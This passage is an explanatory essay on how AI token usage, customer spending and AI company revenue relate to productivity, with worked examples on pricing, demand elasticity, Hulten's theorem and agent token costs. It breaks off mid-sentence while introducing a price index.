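# What AI spending and revenue reveal about productivity

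## Tokens, AI spending, revenue and productivity: what each figure counts

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence rent access to a model running in someone else's data centre. Their staff or software send it requests, and the supplier charges a monthly fee, a price for each small piece of text the model reads or writes, or both. By late 2026 these payments had grown so large that investors, executives and some economists were treating them as evidence about productivity, meaning how much people and firms produce from a given amount of work and equipment. The quality of this evidence depends on what each figure counts, and people often quote one figure when they mean another.

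### From a prompt to an invoice

A token is a small piece of text or other data that an AI model reads or writes, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English averages about four characters, and 100 tokens make about 75 words. Different models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A business that pays for AI by usage is paying for inference, which is usually priced by the token.

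Suppliers count input tokens (the question, plus any documents, instructions and earlier conversation sent with it) separately from output tokens, which the model writes and which cost more. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Pricing* page. The company's top public model costs twice as much, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Cached input, which the supplier has kept from an earlier request, is heavily discounted. Some models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI does not show these as answer text but bills them as output, so the charge for a three-line reply can cover many more tokens than the reply contains.

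When an analyst asks Claude a question that needs a web search, the analyst's program sends the question along with its standing instructions. Anthropic's servers split the text into tokens, the model runs the search, reads the results and writes an answer, and the reply includes a usage record. Anthropic publishes a sample of such a record, with 105 fresh input tokens, 7,345 input tokens written to the cache, 7,123 read from it, 6,039 output tokens and one search. At Opus 5.5 prices, that request costs about 17 cents: 12.1 cents for the output, 3.7 cents for writing to the cache at the five-minute rate, 1 cent for the search, 0.14 cents for reading from the cache and less than 0.05 cents for the fresh input.

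Anthropic adds up such charges and bills the customer each month. When a firm buys Anthropic's own platform through Amazon's cloud marketplace, Anthropic converts the dollar amount into units worth one cent each, and the Amazon bill shows the number of units on a single line. The details remain in Anthropic's online console, but the person who approves the Amazon bill doesn't see the questions, the answers or how anyone used them.

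Customers on flat subscriptions instead pay the same amount each month up to a usage limit, so an extra request within that limit costs them nothing. The fee can be far below the metered price of the same usage. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that his two $100 subscriptions had given him $2,180 of tokens at list price over 30 days. Suppliers have been closing that gap for business customers. Anthropic moved its enterprise plan to $20 per seat plus metered usage, and OpenAI tied the price of its coding product Codex to token use in April 2026. GitHub (2026) announced the same change for its coding assistant Copilot from June, explaining that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference.

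Neither kind of bill is based on results. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September 2026 that she would love to "get us away from token-counting" and have enterprise customers pay only for completed work (Fortune, 2026). Bills for completed work would come much closer to a count of output.

### Five figures that people confuse

Token counts measure activity. Google has cited the token use of its 150 largest customers, about a trillion each in a year, as a sign of how fast its AI business is growing. The technology news site The Decoder objected that the count measures neither revenue nor the value customers received. The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, an hour of coding with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs 70.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the cost falls to 52.5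 cents. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% after its launch, so a customer would have to use five times as many tokens to spend the same amount.

Customers' spending is everything they pay for AI, whether to a model developer, a cloud company or a software firm that builds on someone else's model. AI companies' revenue is what the sellers record. The two totals differ, partly because a dollar can pass through several sellers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026).

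Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing, which gives no token volumes. US rules require oil and gas producers to report how much they produce and the average price they receive, and Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report similar figures. Without them, nobody outside the company can say how much of Anthropic's growth came from more tokens and how much from a shift towards more expensive ones. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters, so usage must have grown faster than the revenue figures suggest.

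Investment in data centres reflects what AI companies and their backers expect customers to want, so it is poor evidence of what customers have gained so far. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than fifty times its revenue for the quarter. It typically signs for capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not they are full.

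The value of the work done is how much a drafted contract or repaired program is worth to the firm after somebody has checked it. People would like to know this value, but no invoice records it.

### A small firm buys AI

Three measures from economics connect the bill to productivity, and a made-up translation agency is enough to show how they work.

The agency sells $2 million of translations a year. It spends $400,000 on intermediate inputs, which are things it buys from others and uses up, such as office rent, software and freelancers' work. Its value added, the value of its output minus its intermediate inputs, is $1.6 million. The staff work 16,000 hours, so labour productivity, or value added per hour worked, is $100. Wages are $50 an hour, or $800,000 in total, which leaves half of value added for the owners and their equipment.

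Total factor productivity sets output against all measured inputs combined, mainly labour and capital. Economists usually estimate its growth by taking the growth of value added and subtracting the growth of hours and of capital, each weighted by its share of income:

growth in total factor productivity ≈ growth in value added − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

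Now the agency buys $100,000 of tokens a year as another intermediate input. Prices and equipment stay the same, and the table shows four possible outcomes for the year.

| | Before AI | No effect | Bill just covered | Large gain | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,100,000 | $2,260,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Other purchases | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
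| AI bill | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value added | $1,600,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,760,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Hours worked | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| Labour productivity | $100 | $93.75 | $100 | $110 | $107 |
| Change in total factor productivity | | −6% | 0 | +10% | about 0 |

The AI supplier records the same $100,000 in revenue in all four cases, whether the agency wasted the money or gained a lot from it.

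In the column where extra sales just cover the AI bill, the agency's productivity does not change, because a firm becomes more productive only to the extent that AI is worth more than it costs. In the last column, the agency saves 2,000 hours of wages, or $100,000. This equals the AI bill, so the owners are no better off. Labour productivity still rises 7%, because the agency has replaced hours on its payroll with a purchase, much as it would by hiring a subcontractor. Total factor productivity counts both the hours saved and the AI purchased, so it stays roughly flat. Whether AI appears to have raised productivity can therefore depend on which of the two measures a report uses.

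### The inference from spending to value

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said firms are surprised by their AI bills but accept them because they are getting the productivity gains "or they just wouldn't be paying the bills", in remarks quoted in The Transcript's *Catalyst Watch*. Levie sells software to such firms, so he hears from them directly but also has a reason to be optimistic.

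A firm can compare what AI adds to its business with what it costs. If the cost were higher, the firm would cut back, and little stops it from doing so. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic, which is bound to its computing contracts, with its customers, who can leave at any time. Enterprise deals do tend to run for a year, but the metered part of the bill shrinks as soon as staff use less. Yet firms keep paying, and pay more each quarter. One bad purchase could be a mistake or an experiment, but repeated purchases at rising volume by thousands of firms with finance departments are much harder to explain that way. So AI must be worth at least its price to the firms that buy it, and adding up what they pay gives a minimum for its total value without measuring any output. On this reasoning, Anthropic's customers received at least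 $17.0 billion of value in the third quarter of 2026, and that minimum rose by more than $5 billion in three months.

Several industry observers make similar arguments. Willison takes complaints about rising bills as a sign that the products are useful, arguing that a well-priced product makes customers "suck air through their teeth and then say yes". The analyst Azeem Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, treats Anthropic's satisfied customers and cash flow as evidence that AI is "real". In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an investment analyst noted that more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate of over $1 million a year by April 2026, and called the revenue repeatable though not necessarily contractual. The research firm SemiAnalysis takes continued enterprise spending as evidence of strong demand. It also found that most of the 50 or more companies it spoke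 to cap what employees may spend, at $250 a month in one case and $500 in another. These caps suggest that firms are monitoring their spending, which supports the argument, but they may equally suggest that firms doubt that every employee's use is worth the cost.

Token counts are attractive partly because they arrive almost in real time. The economist Diane Coyle wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) that gross domestic product is at best a lagging indicator of structural change, and steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described a future in which people buy intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water, and Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* describes how economists hope to use token counts. Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu used records of 380 trillion tokens from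 OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, to find out which firms' share prices rise when AI use rises. The records cover about 2% of global use and over-represent heavy, price-conscious users. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may prove wrong.

The figures are also precise, and unlike survey answers about hours saved, they reflect money actually spent. But as The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* describes, firms know their costs ever more exactly while the benefits stay vague, so token use becomes a stand-in for value. Uber is the best-known case. It spent its planned AI budget for 2026 within a few months, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the share of code written with Claude to a matching rise in useful features for customers. Willison attributes the overspending to an ordinary forecasting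 error, since Uber set its budget before the tool became good. He is probably right about the budget, but Macdonald was saying that Uber could not tell what it had got for its money, and inferring value from spending assumes that buyers can tell. Other firms had the same trouble. The journalist Derek Thompson says that in about the second quarter of 2026, companies with token bills in the millions began to ask what the money was for. By August, executives who had encouraged as much use as possible were trying to cut it, according to the Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026).

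To get from a paid bill to a more productive economy, a good many things have to hold:

1. The buyer can judge what the service is worth, and the person choosing to use it bears the cost.
2. A token stands for about the same amount of work from one model, task or year to the next. Otherwise growth in tokens is not growth in work.
3. The totals for spending and revenue count each dollar once.
4. Paid use is a fair guide to all use. People also benefit from AI that they get free, and here the error runs the other way, with revenue understating the value.
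5. Staff use tokens to get work done, and not because an employer ranks them by consumption.
6. People who use more tokens finish more work of the same quality, after the time they spend checking and repairing it.
7. The extra work raises the firm's value added. A comparison between firms also has to rule out a selection effect, a difference that was there beforehand, such as better-run firms choosing to buy more AI.
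8. National statistics record the spending and the resulting output in a way that lets a gain appear.
9. The gains are large enough, and spread across enough of the economy, to move national productivity.

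## When the price a buyer pays shows what the service is worth

A business that knows what a service is worth keeps buying it until one more unit would be worth less than the price. The price therefore shows marginal value, the value of the last unit bought. The earlier units were worth more to the buyer than they cost, so the total value is higher than the amount the buyer spent. For example, a household pays almost nothing for its last litre of tap water each day but would pay a lot to avoid losing the first.

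### A thousand jobs worth ten dollars or less

Suppose the translation agency has 1,000 small jobs a month that an AI service could do, such as checking a glossary or drafting a reply to a client. The most useful job is worth about $10 to the agency, and each further job is worth one cent less than the one before. If the service charges a price P for each completed job, the agency buys the quantity Q at which

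P = 10 − 0.01Q

At $4 a job, the agency buys 600 jobs, because the 600th is worth $4 to it, and it spends $2,400. All 600 jobs together are worth 10 × 600 − 0.005 × 600², or $4,200. The $1,800 difference is the consumer surplus, the most the agency would have paid minus what it did pay.

| Price per job | Jobs bought | Spending | Total value | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 200 | $1,600 | $1,800 | $200 |
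| $5 | 500 | $2,500 | $3,750 | $1,250 |
| $4 | 600 | $2,400 | $4,200 | $1,800 |
| $1 | 900 | $900 | $4,950 | $4,050 |

If the price falls from $4 to $1, spending drops by more than 60% while total value rises by 18%. Anyone judging the service by its seller's revenue would think it was failing. If the price falls from $8 to $5, revenue rises by only $900 while value rises by $1,950.

Spending is below total value in every row, so it is a lower bound on that value. It is a weak guide to productivity, though, because it shows only that the surplus is not negative. If each of the 600 jobs were worth $4.01, the agency would still spend $2,400 and gain $6.

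Growth in spending best matches growth in value when the price stays the same and more customers of the same kind arrive. Two such agencies spend twice as much as one and gain twice as much. When models improve, the two growth rates diverge again. If an improvement doubles what each job is worth to the agency, the agency buys 800 jobs at $4 each. Its spending rises by a third, to $3,200, while the value it gets more than doubles, to $9,600.

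### How much more people buy when prices fall

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. The number is negative because people buy less when the price goes up, but economists often drop the minus sign. A small price cut raises spending if the elasticity is above one, lowers it if the elasticity is below one, and leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is one. On the agency's demand line, the elasticity is 4 at a price of $8 and 0.67 at $4.

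Much of the public argument about AI prices concerns this elasticity, usually under the name of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine made its use more efficient. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees "Jevons paradox in action" in the AI market, where token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023 while spending has risen. Falling prices can have caused that rise only if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, spending rose for some other reason and would have risen more without the price cuts.

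In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand from prices and daily token counts on OpenRouter. They used open-source models, which many companies can host, and compared hosts selling the same model on the same day. Comparing different models would have been misleading, because better models both cost more and attract more use. Their regression controls for each host's usual popularity with that model, its speed and the length of text it accepts. Over 32,539 observations, a 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more tokens, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

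The elasticity should be smaller for the market as a whole, because a customer who moves to a cheaper host appears to respond strongly to price even though total use has not changed. Some of these moves may not be the customer's decision, since OpenRouter's software can pick the host and takes price into account. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, because a firm may need many months to decide how to use cheaper tokens.

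Even at an elasticity of 1.1, price cuts raise revenue very little. Halving the price multiplies the number of tokens bought by 2 to the power of 1.1, or 2.14, but each token costs half as much, so spending rises by only 7%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. For price cuts alone to produce that rise at this elasticity, prices would have had to fall by a factor of tens of billions.

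Most of the growth must therefore have come from shifts in demand: buyers wanted more at any given price. Traffic on OpenRouter also suggests this. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed its growth from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price paid fell by only about 17% a year. Part of that growth came from OpenRouter itself becoming more popular, but no plausible response to the lower price would be nearly large enough to explain it.

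This changes how to interpret Slok's evidence. Analysts at the consultancy Bain, whose figures Rogelberg also reports, found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew to 5.5 times its earlier level. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would only slightly more than double use. The analysts point to firms upgrading to newer models and software agents using more tokens per query, both of which are shifts in demand. Effective token prices then almost stopped falling for a while, declining only 6% in the first five months of 2026, according to YipitData's *AI & Software*.

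Demand for AI can rise because AI has become more useful, but also because more managers have heard of it or have decided that they would look bad if they didn't use it.

### Later estimates and a summer sale

Later studies have not agreed on an estimate. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) gets 0.78 assuming the whole market is twice the use observed on OpenRouter, and 1.10 assuming it is one and a half times that use. Individual models rarely change price, so Lisk had to group them by developer and market tier. A group's average price can fall just because users switch to a cheaper model within it, and the method can only partly correct for that.

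Zhang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model version, but they give a good reason to distrust it. A seller facing an elasticity below one could raise its price, lose a smaller percentage of its sales than it added to the price, and have less computing to pay for. It would be odd for every AI company to leave its price unchanged in that position. Working backwards from the companies' profit margins gives roughly 1.4 to 1.9, and the responses to actual list-price changes give 0.87 with a wide margin of error. Their full range runs from 0.7 to about 2. Like the host comparison, these figures include switching between rival products, and none comes from a price experiment. The 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports no elasticity in its abstract.

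The main conclusion holds despite the disagreement. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and we count model improvements as price cuts, so that the price of a given level of performance falls by 71% a year, as Zhang and colleagues estimate. Spending would then grow to about 3.4 times its starting level in a year, whereas spending on Anthropic's services grew to twelve times.

The closest thing to an experiment was a sale on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026, when developers could buy two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price. Three days into the sale, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total discounts to 60% and 90%. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily token use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. It rose to 1.1 times for Sol, a sister model that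 launched on the same day and stayed at full price.

Those figures imply elasticities of roughly 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. They also imply that spending more than doubled on Terra and rose by about 40% on Luna. OpenRouter earns fees on this traffic and has an interest in showing that discounts work, but the jump in use is too large and sudden to doubt. It is less clear how much of that use was new. Terra and Luna together rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens, and about three quarters of that gain came from the share of other companies' models. But shares must add up to 100%, so those models could lose share even if their use didn't fall. Token counts also rose at most of the other large developers, though not at Anthropic.

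When the sale ended, Terra and Luna went back to their new list prices, which doubled what customers paid. Yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. Use could not have risen with the price if the demand curve had stayed fixed. Part of the increase came from use still building up early in the sale, but it seems that customers also tried the models, liked them and shifted their work over. Six days is too short to show a response to price that takes weeks to appear, and a method that compares hosts day by day would also largely miss it.

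A better estimate of the elasticity would be useful because the size of the surplus also depends on it. If demand follows a straight line, surplus equals spending divided by twice the elasticity. Each dollar spent then yields a surplus of 25 cents at an elasticity of 2 and 71 cents at 0.7, so the same revenue can come with very different surpluses. These ratios shouldn't be applied to Anthropic's revenue, because real demand may not follow a straight line and none of these studies measures the elasticity of the whole market.

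### Hulten's theorem

Spending is much better at answering a narrower question, namely how much a small improvement in AI would add to output. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient competitive economy,

growth in output ≈ (spending on the input ÷ total output) × growth in the input's efficiency

If firms spend 1% of gross domestic product on AI, and AI becomes 10% more efficient, output rises by about 0.1%.

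The same reasoning works for one firm. When the translation agency spends $100,000 on AI out of sales of $2.1 million, AI's share of sales is 4.8%, and a 10% improvement in AI raises output by about 0.48%, or $10,000. The agency is getting extra AI work that would have cost $10,000 at the old price, and at the margin that work is worth what it would have cost, so nobody has to measure what the AI does. The calculation is a useful check on large claims, because a modest improvement in an input that makes up a small share of sales can raise output only slightly.

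The theorem is accurate only for small changes. In the example of the 1,000 jobs, the price is $4 and spending is $2,400. If a 10% gain in efficiency lowers the price to $3.64, the agency's surplus rises by $225. The theorem gives $240 if we use the 10% gain in efficiency and $218 if we use the 9% fall in price. Both are close enough. If the price falls to $1 instead, the surplus rises by $2,250, but the theorem gives $7,200 if we call the change a 300% gain in efficiency and $1,800 if we call it a 75% fall in price. AI has been improving fast enough to make this ambiguity a practical problem.

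New products are an extreme case. Businesses spent almost nothing on AI chatbots in 2022, so applying the theorem with that year's spending would have put the value of the next several years of improvements at almost nothing.

The theorem also assumes that prices equal the cost of producing one more unit. Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73% for AI developers, so a dollar's worth of tokens costs about 27 cents to serve. An extra job worth a dollar to the buyer therefore uses far less than a dollar of resources, and when use expands, output rises by more than the formula predicts. Firms may also be slow to move staff and equipment to where the improved input makes them most useful, which would delay the gain. And if buyers misjudge what AI does for them, the spending share is the wrong weight.

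### Buyers who pay more than they gain

The price buyers pay for AI is a lower bound on its worth to them only if they can judge that worth, pay for it themselves and are free to stop. AI customers are clearly free to stop, but they may not meet the other two conditions.

When an employer pays for AI, each job is free to the employee, so in the example the agency's staff run all 1,000 jobs, including the ones worth a few cents. At $4 a job, the agency spends $4,000 and gets $5,000 of value. It still comes out ahead because the best jobs are worth so much. But if it had stopped at 600 jobs, it would have saved $1,600 and given up only $800 of value. Employers can make this worse by rewarding heavy use.

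The lower bound on the total can therefore hold despite a lot of waste, but only if some uses are worth far more than they cost. An agency whose jobs were all worth $3.50, and whose managers believed they were worth $4.50, would lose money on every one. Waste also invalidates any inference from growth, which is a problem for the argument from AI revenue because it relies heavily on how fast that revenue is rising.

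Experimenting is a better reason to overpay. A firm that spends $50,000 to find out whether AI can handle its customer complaints may be acting sensibly even if the answer is no. It is paying for information, so the AI's output need not be worth $50,000. Much AI use looks like this. In the Azure data, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their use, which the researchers interpret as a sign that firms were trying out the others. More than 100,000 OpenRouter customers used Terra or Luna during the sale, but only 32% of them used either model in the six days afterwards.

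When firms buy AI for fear of being left behind, each may be right to buy it, yet their total spending can overstate what AI adds to the economy. For example, two rival translation agencies might each stand to lose $150,000 of profit to the other by being the only one without AI. If both pay $100,000 for it and keep the clients they had, each has made a good decision, because it spent less than it would have lost. But together they have spent $200,000 and produced nothing extra, unless their translations got better or cheaper. Each agency's spending is therefore a lower bound on what AI is worth to it, given what its rival does, but puts no bound on what AI adds to the economy.

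Budget caps, by contrast, can keep the price below what the last job is worth. Rogelberg mentions a report that Uber now limits monthly AI spending to $1,500 per employee. If a cap stops our agency at 400 jobs, the last job it buys is worth $6, but the price is still $4.

### Whether repeat purchases correct the mistakes

The usual reply is that buyers correct such mistakes when they decide whether to renew, so a service they have renewed several times should be worth what they pay for it.

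There is little public evidence on renewals. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, follows groups of users who started with a given model in the same month. Most groups shrink quickly. The groups that kept the most users, including those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, still had about 40% of them in the fifth month.

These figures count people who leave a model, and many of them will have switched to another, so the figures are weaker evidence against the reply than they first appear. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that the average OpenRouter account uses more than five models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer versions from rivals, and that this happens inside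 applications that keep buying AI. A firm that replaces its model every few months is still a repeat customer for AI as a whole, and is fairly attentive to what it buys.

Counting customers also gives too much weight to small ones. After the summer sale, most of the people who had tried Terra and Luna were gone, yet total use went up, so OpenRouter infers that the customers who stayed were far larger than the typical one. The lower bound depends on spending, and a much larger share of spending than of customers appears to stay. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch by changing one line of code, and large companies with negotiated contracts are largely missing from its data.

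Repeat buying corrects a mistake only if the buyer can see it. A developer whose program stops working knows at once that a model has failed. Uber's managers would not have learned from another month of bills what they were getting from Claude. Firms in that position may renew because their competitors do.

Buyers have also had little time to judge whether the service is worth its price. If every customer Anthropic had a year earlier had renewed at the same level, those customers would account for only about 8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Metered customers get feedback much sooner, and up to two thirds of that revenue could be spending carried over from the previous quarter. At least a third was new spending that customers had not yet renewed.

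While many companies were questioning their token bills, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144% the quarter before. Continued growth under such scrutiny is probably the best evidence that much of the spending is worth its cost. The evidence is limited because total revenue doesn't show whether older customers kept up their spending or new ones replaced what they cut.

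## Why a token is not a constant unit of output

A bill can show that a buyer valued AI, but not how much work the buyer got for the money. The number of tokens doesn't reliably measure that work either. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy wherever someone buys it, but two AI systems can use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job.

### One repair, counted five ways

Suppose a software firm asks a coding agent, a program that lets a model work in steps, to fix a bug. At each step, the model reads a file, edits it or runs a test, then uses the result to choose what to do next. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the program resends the whole conversation each time.

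In this made-up case, the instructions and the bug report take up 10,000 tokens. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of file contents or test results, so the conversation grows by 2,000. Over n steps, the number of input tokens is

10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1)

An agent that finishes in 10 steps reads 190,000 tokens and writes 5,000, while one that takes 30 steps reads 1,170,000 and writes 15,000. The longer run has three times as many steps but uses about six times as many tokens, because each step resends the conversation so far, which keeps growing. In the 30-step run, 94% of the input is text that the program had already sent.

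Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, points out that it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model processes. The table uses the October 2026 prices per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5: $4 for fresh input, $5 for writing to the cache, $0.20 for reading from it and $20 for output.

| Set-up | Tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, no caching | 195,000 | $0.86 |
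| Ten steps, caching | 195,000 | $0.27 |
| Ten steps, caching, text split into 30% more tokens | 253,500 | $0.35 |
| Thirty steps, caching | 1,185,000 | $0.86 |
| Thirty steps that fail, then ten that succeed, caching | 1,380,000 | $1.13 |

The firm gets the same bug fixed in every row. The token count varies sevenfold and the bill fourfold, but they don't vary together. The first and fourth set-ups cost the same, although one uses six times as many tokens as the other.

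The third row is there because developers use different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. A tokenizer usually keeps common strings of letters whole and breaks rare ones into pieces, so the count depends on which strings its developer treated as common. When a developer changes its tokenizer, customers' token counts can change even for the same text.

### Longer runs and failed runs

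Real agents also use most of their tokens to reread text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 real programming problems, four times each, and tested whether the repairs worked. This agent work took about 3,500 times as many tokens as answering a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest category at every stage of the work in both tokens and dollars, even though it is the cheapest kind of token.

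In one run, Sonnet took 31 rounds to repair a fault in astropy, a software library for astronomers. The cost of rereading the conversation rose steadily. The expensive rounds were the ones that added something new, such as the plan in round 1, a test file in round 10, test results in rounds 23 and 28, and the closing summary in round 31.

The mix of tokens depends on how the developer sets up the work. *Tokenomics* (2026) examined systems in which several agents share a software project. Over 30 tasks, input made up only 53.9% of tokens, while output made up 24.4% and reasoning 21.6%. Code review used 59.4% of all tokens. The review may be worth its cost, but a system that wrote better code the first time would need less of it and use fewer tokens.

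The number of tokens an agent uses on a task also depends on its instructions and the programming language. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful specification can substantially cut the tokens an agent uses on some tasks. According to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), agents can use far more tokens in less common programming languages, partly because they struggle with the syntax. Some agents also kept polishing a program after it had passed every test.

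Bai and colleagues tested whether longer runs solve more problems, which could make a token count a rough guide to output. They ranked each model's four attempts at a problem by cost and found that the success rate rose a little from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents were much more likely to reopen and re-edit files they had already worked on. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another.

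No one set the length of these runs in advance, and a run may be long because the agent made a mistake early on. The comparison therefore can't show whether a larger budget would have helped or a smaller one would have done no harm. But more expensive attempts at the same problem were hardly more likely to succeed, so a higher token bill is little evidence that an attempt worked.

Token use also differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than OpenAI's GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so the differences were not simply due to some models solving harder problems. Models that used more tokens tended to solve more problems overall, but GPT-5 did well with few tokens, and Kimi-K2 used the most and solved the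 fewest.

Customers pay for tokens even when the model fails, and the models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the ones they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

Tokens are also a poor measure of the human work an agent replaces. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take a person, and the estimates matched token use only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement). Of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

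These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do the same work with fewer tokens. That would help customers but make token counts even harder to compare over time.

### What growth in published totals can mean

Companies and governments publish totals that add all these tokens together. Google's model interfaces, which developers use to connect their programs to its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month. This count is narrower than the monthly total for all products that Google has sometimes quoted. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave only the narrower count, which was about 22 billion a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

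So this traffic doubled in about six months. Pichai also said Google was still short of computing capacity. When a supplier can't meet demand, growth in tokens partly reflects how fast it adds machines and makes them more efficient.

China's National Data Administration put the country's daily use at 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion for June. But 140 trillion is the safer number to quote, because the official report on China's internet published in November still used the March figure, according to *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026).

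Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, has called token use a key indicator of how much value the AI industry creates. It is easier to see what such a total can and can't show by splitting it up:

tokens = users × tasks per user × model calls per task × tokens per call

Growth in the first two terms means people are giving AI more work, though it doesn't show whether the work succeeds. Growth in the last two means each task takes more tokens. If every firm in the bug example moved from the ten-step agent to the 30-step one, the national token total for bug repairs would rise sixfold with no increase in the number of repairs.

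The last two terms have clearly been growing. Daily use in China grew more than a thousandfold in about two years, from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) connects the rise to agents, which can turn one instruction into many model calls. Token use also depends on the task. An industry analyst quoted in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* noted that making a short drama with AI can use many more tokens than writing an article.

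Liu said in November that his agency would improve standards for metering, billing and assessing the quality of tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). Better metering would make totals easier to compare, but it wouldn't make tokens equally useful. Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, call tokens "heterogeneous economic objects", because a short instruction can shape a whole answer while a redundant passage adds almost nothing.

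### How economists turn dollars into quantities

Economists can estimate quantities without treating every token as equal. They divide the growth in spending by the change in price. If spending on bread doubles while the price of a loaf halves, people are buying four times as much bread. For AI, the price has to be adjusted for quality, which means measuring the price of a service at a fixed level of performance. A better model at the old price counts as a price cut.

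The most ambitious attempt so far is by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. They built their price index as follows:

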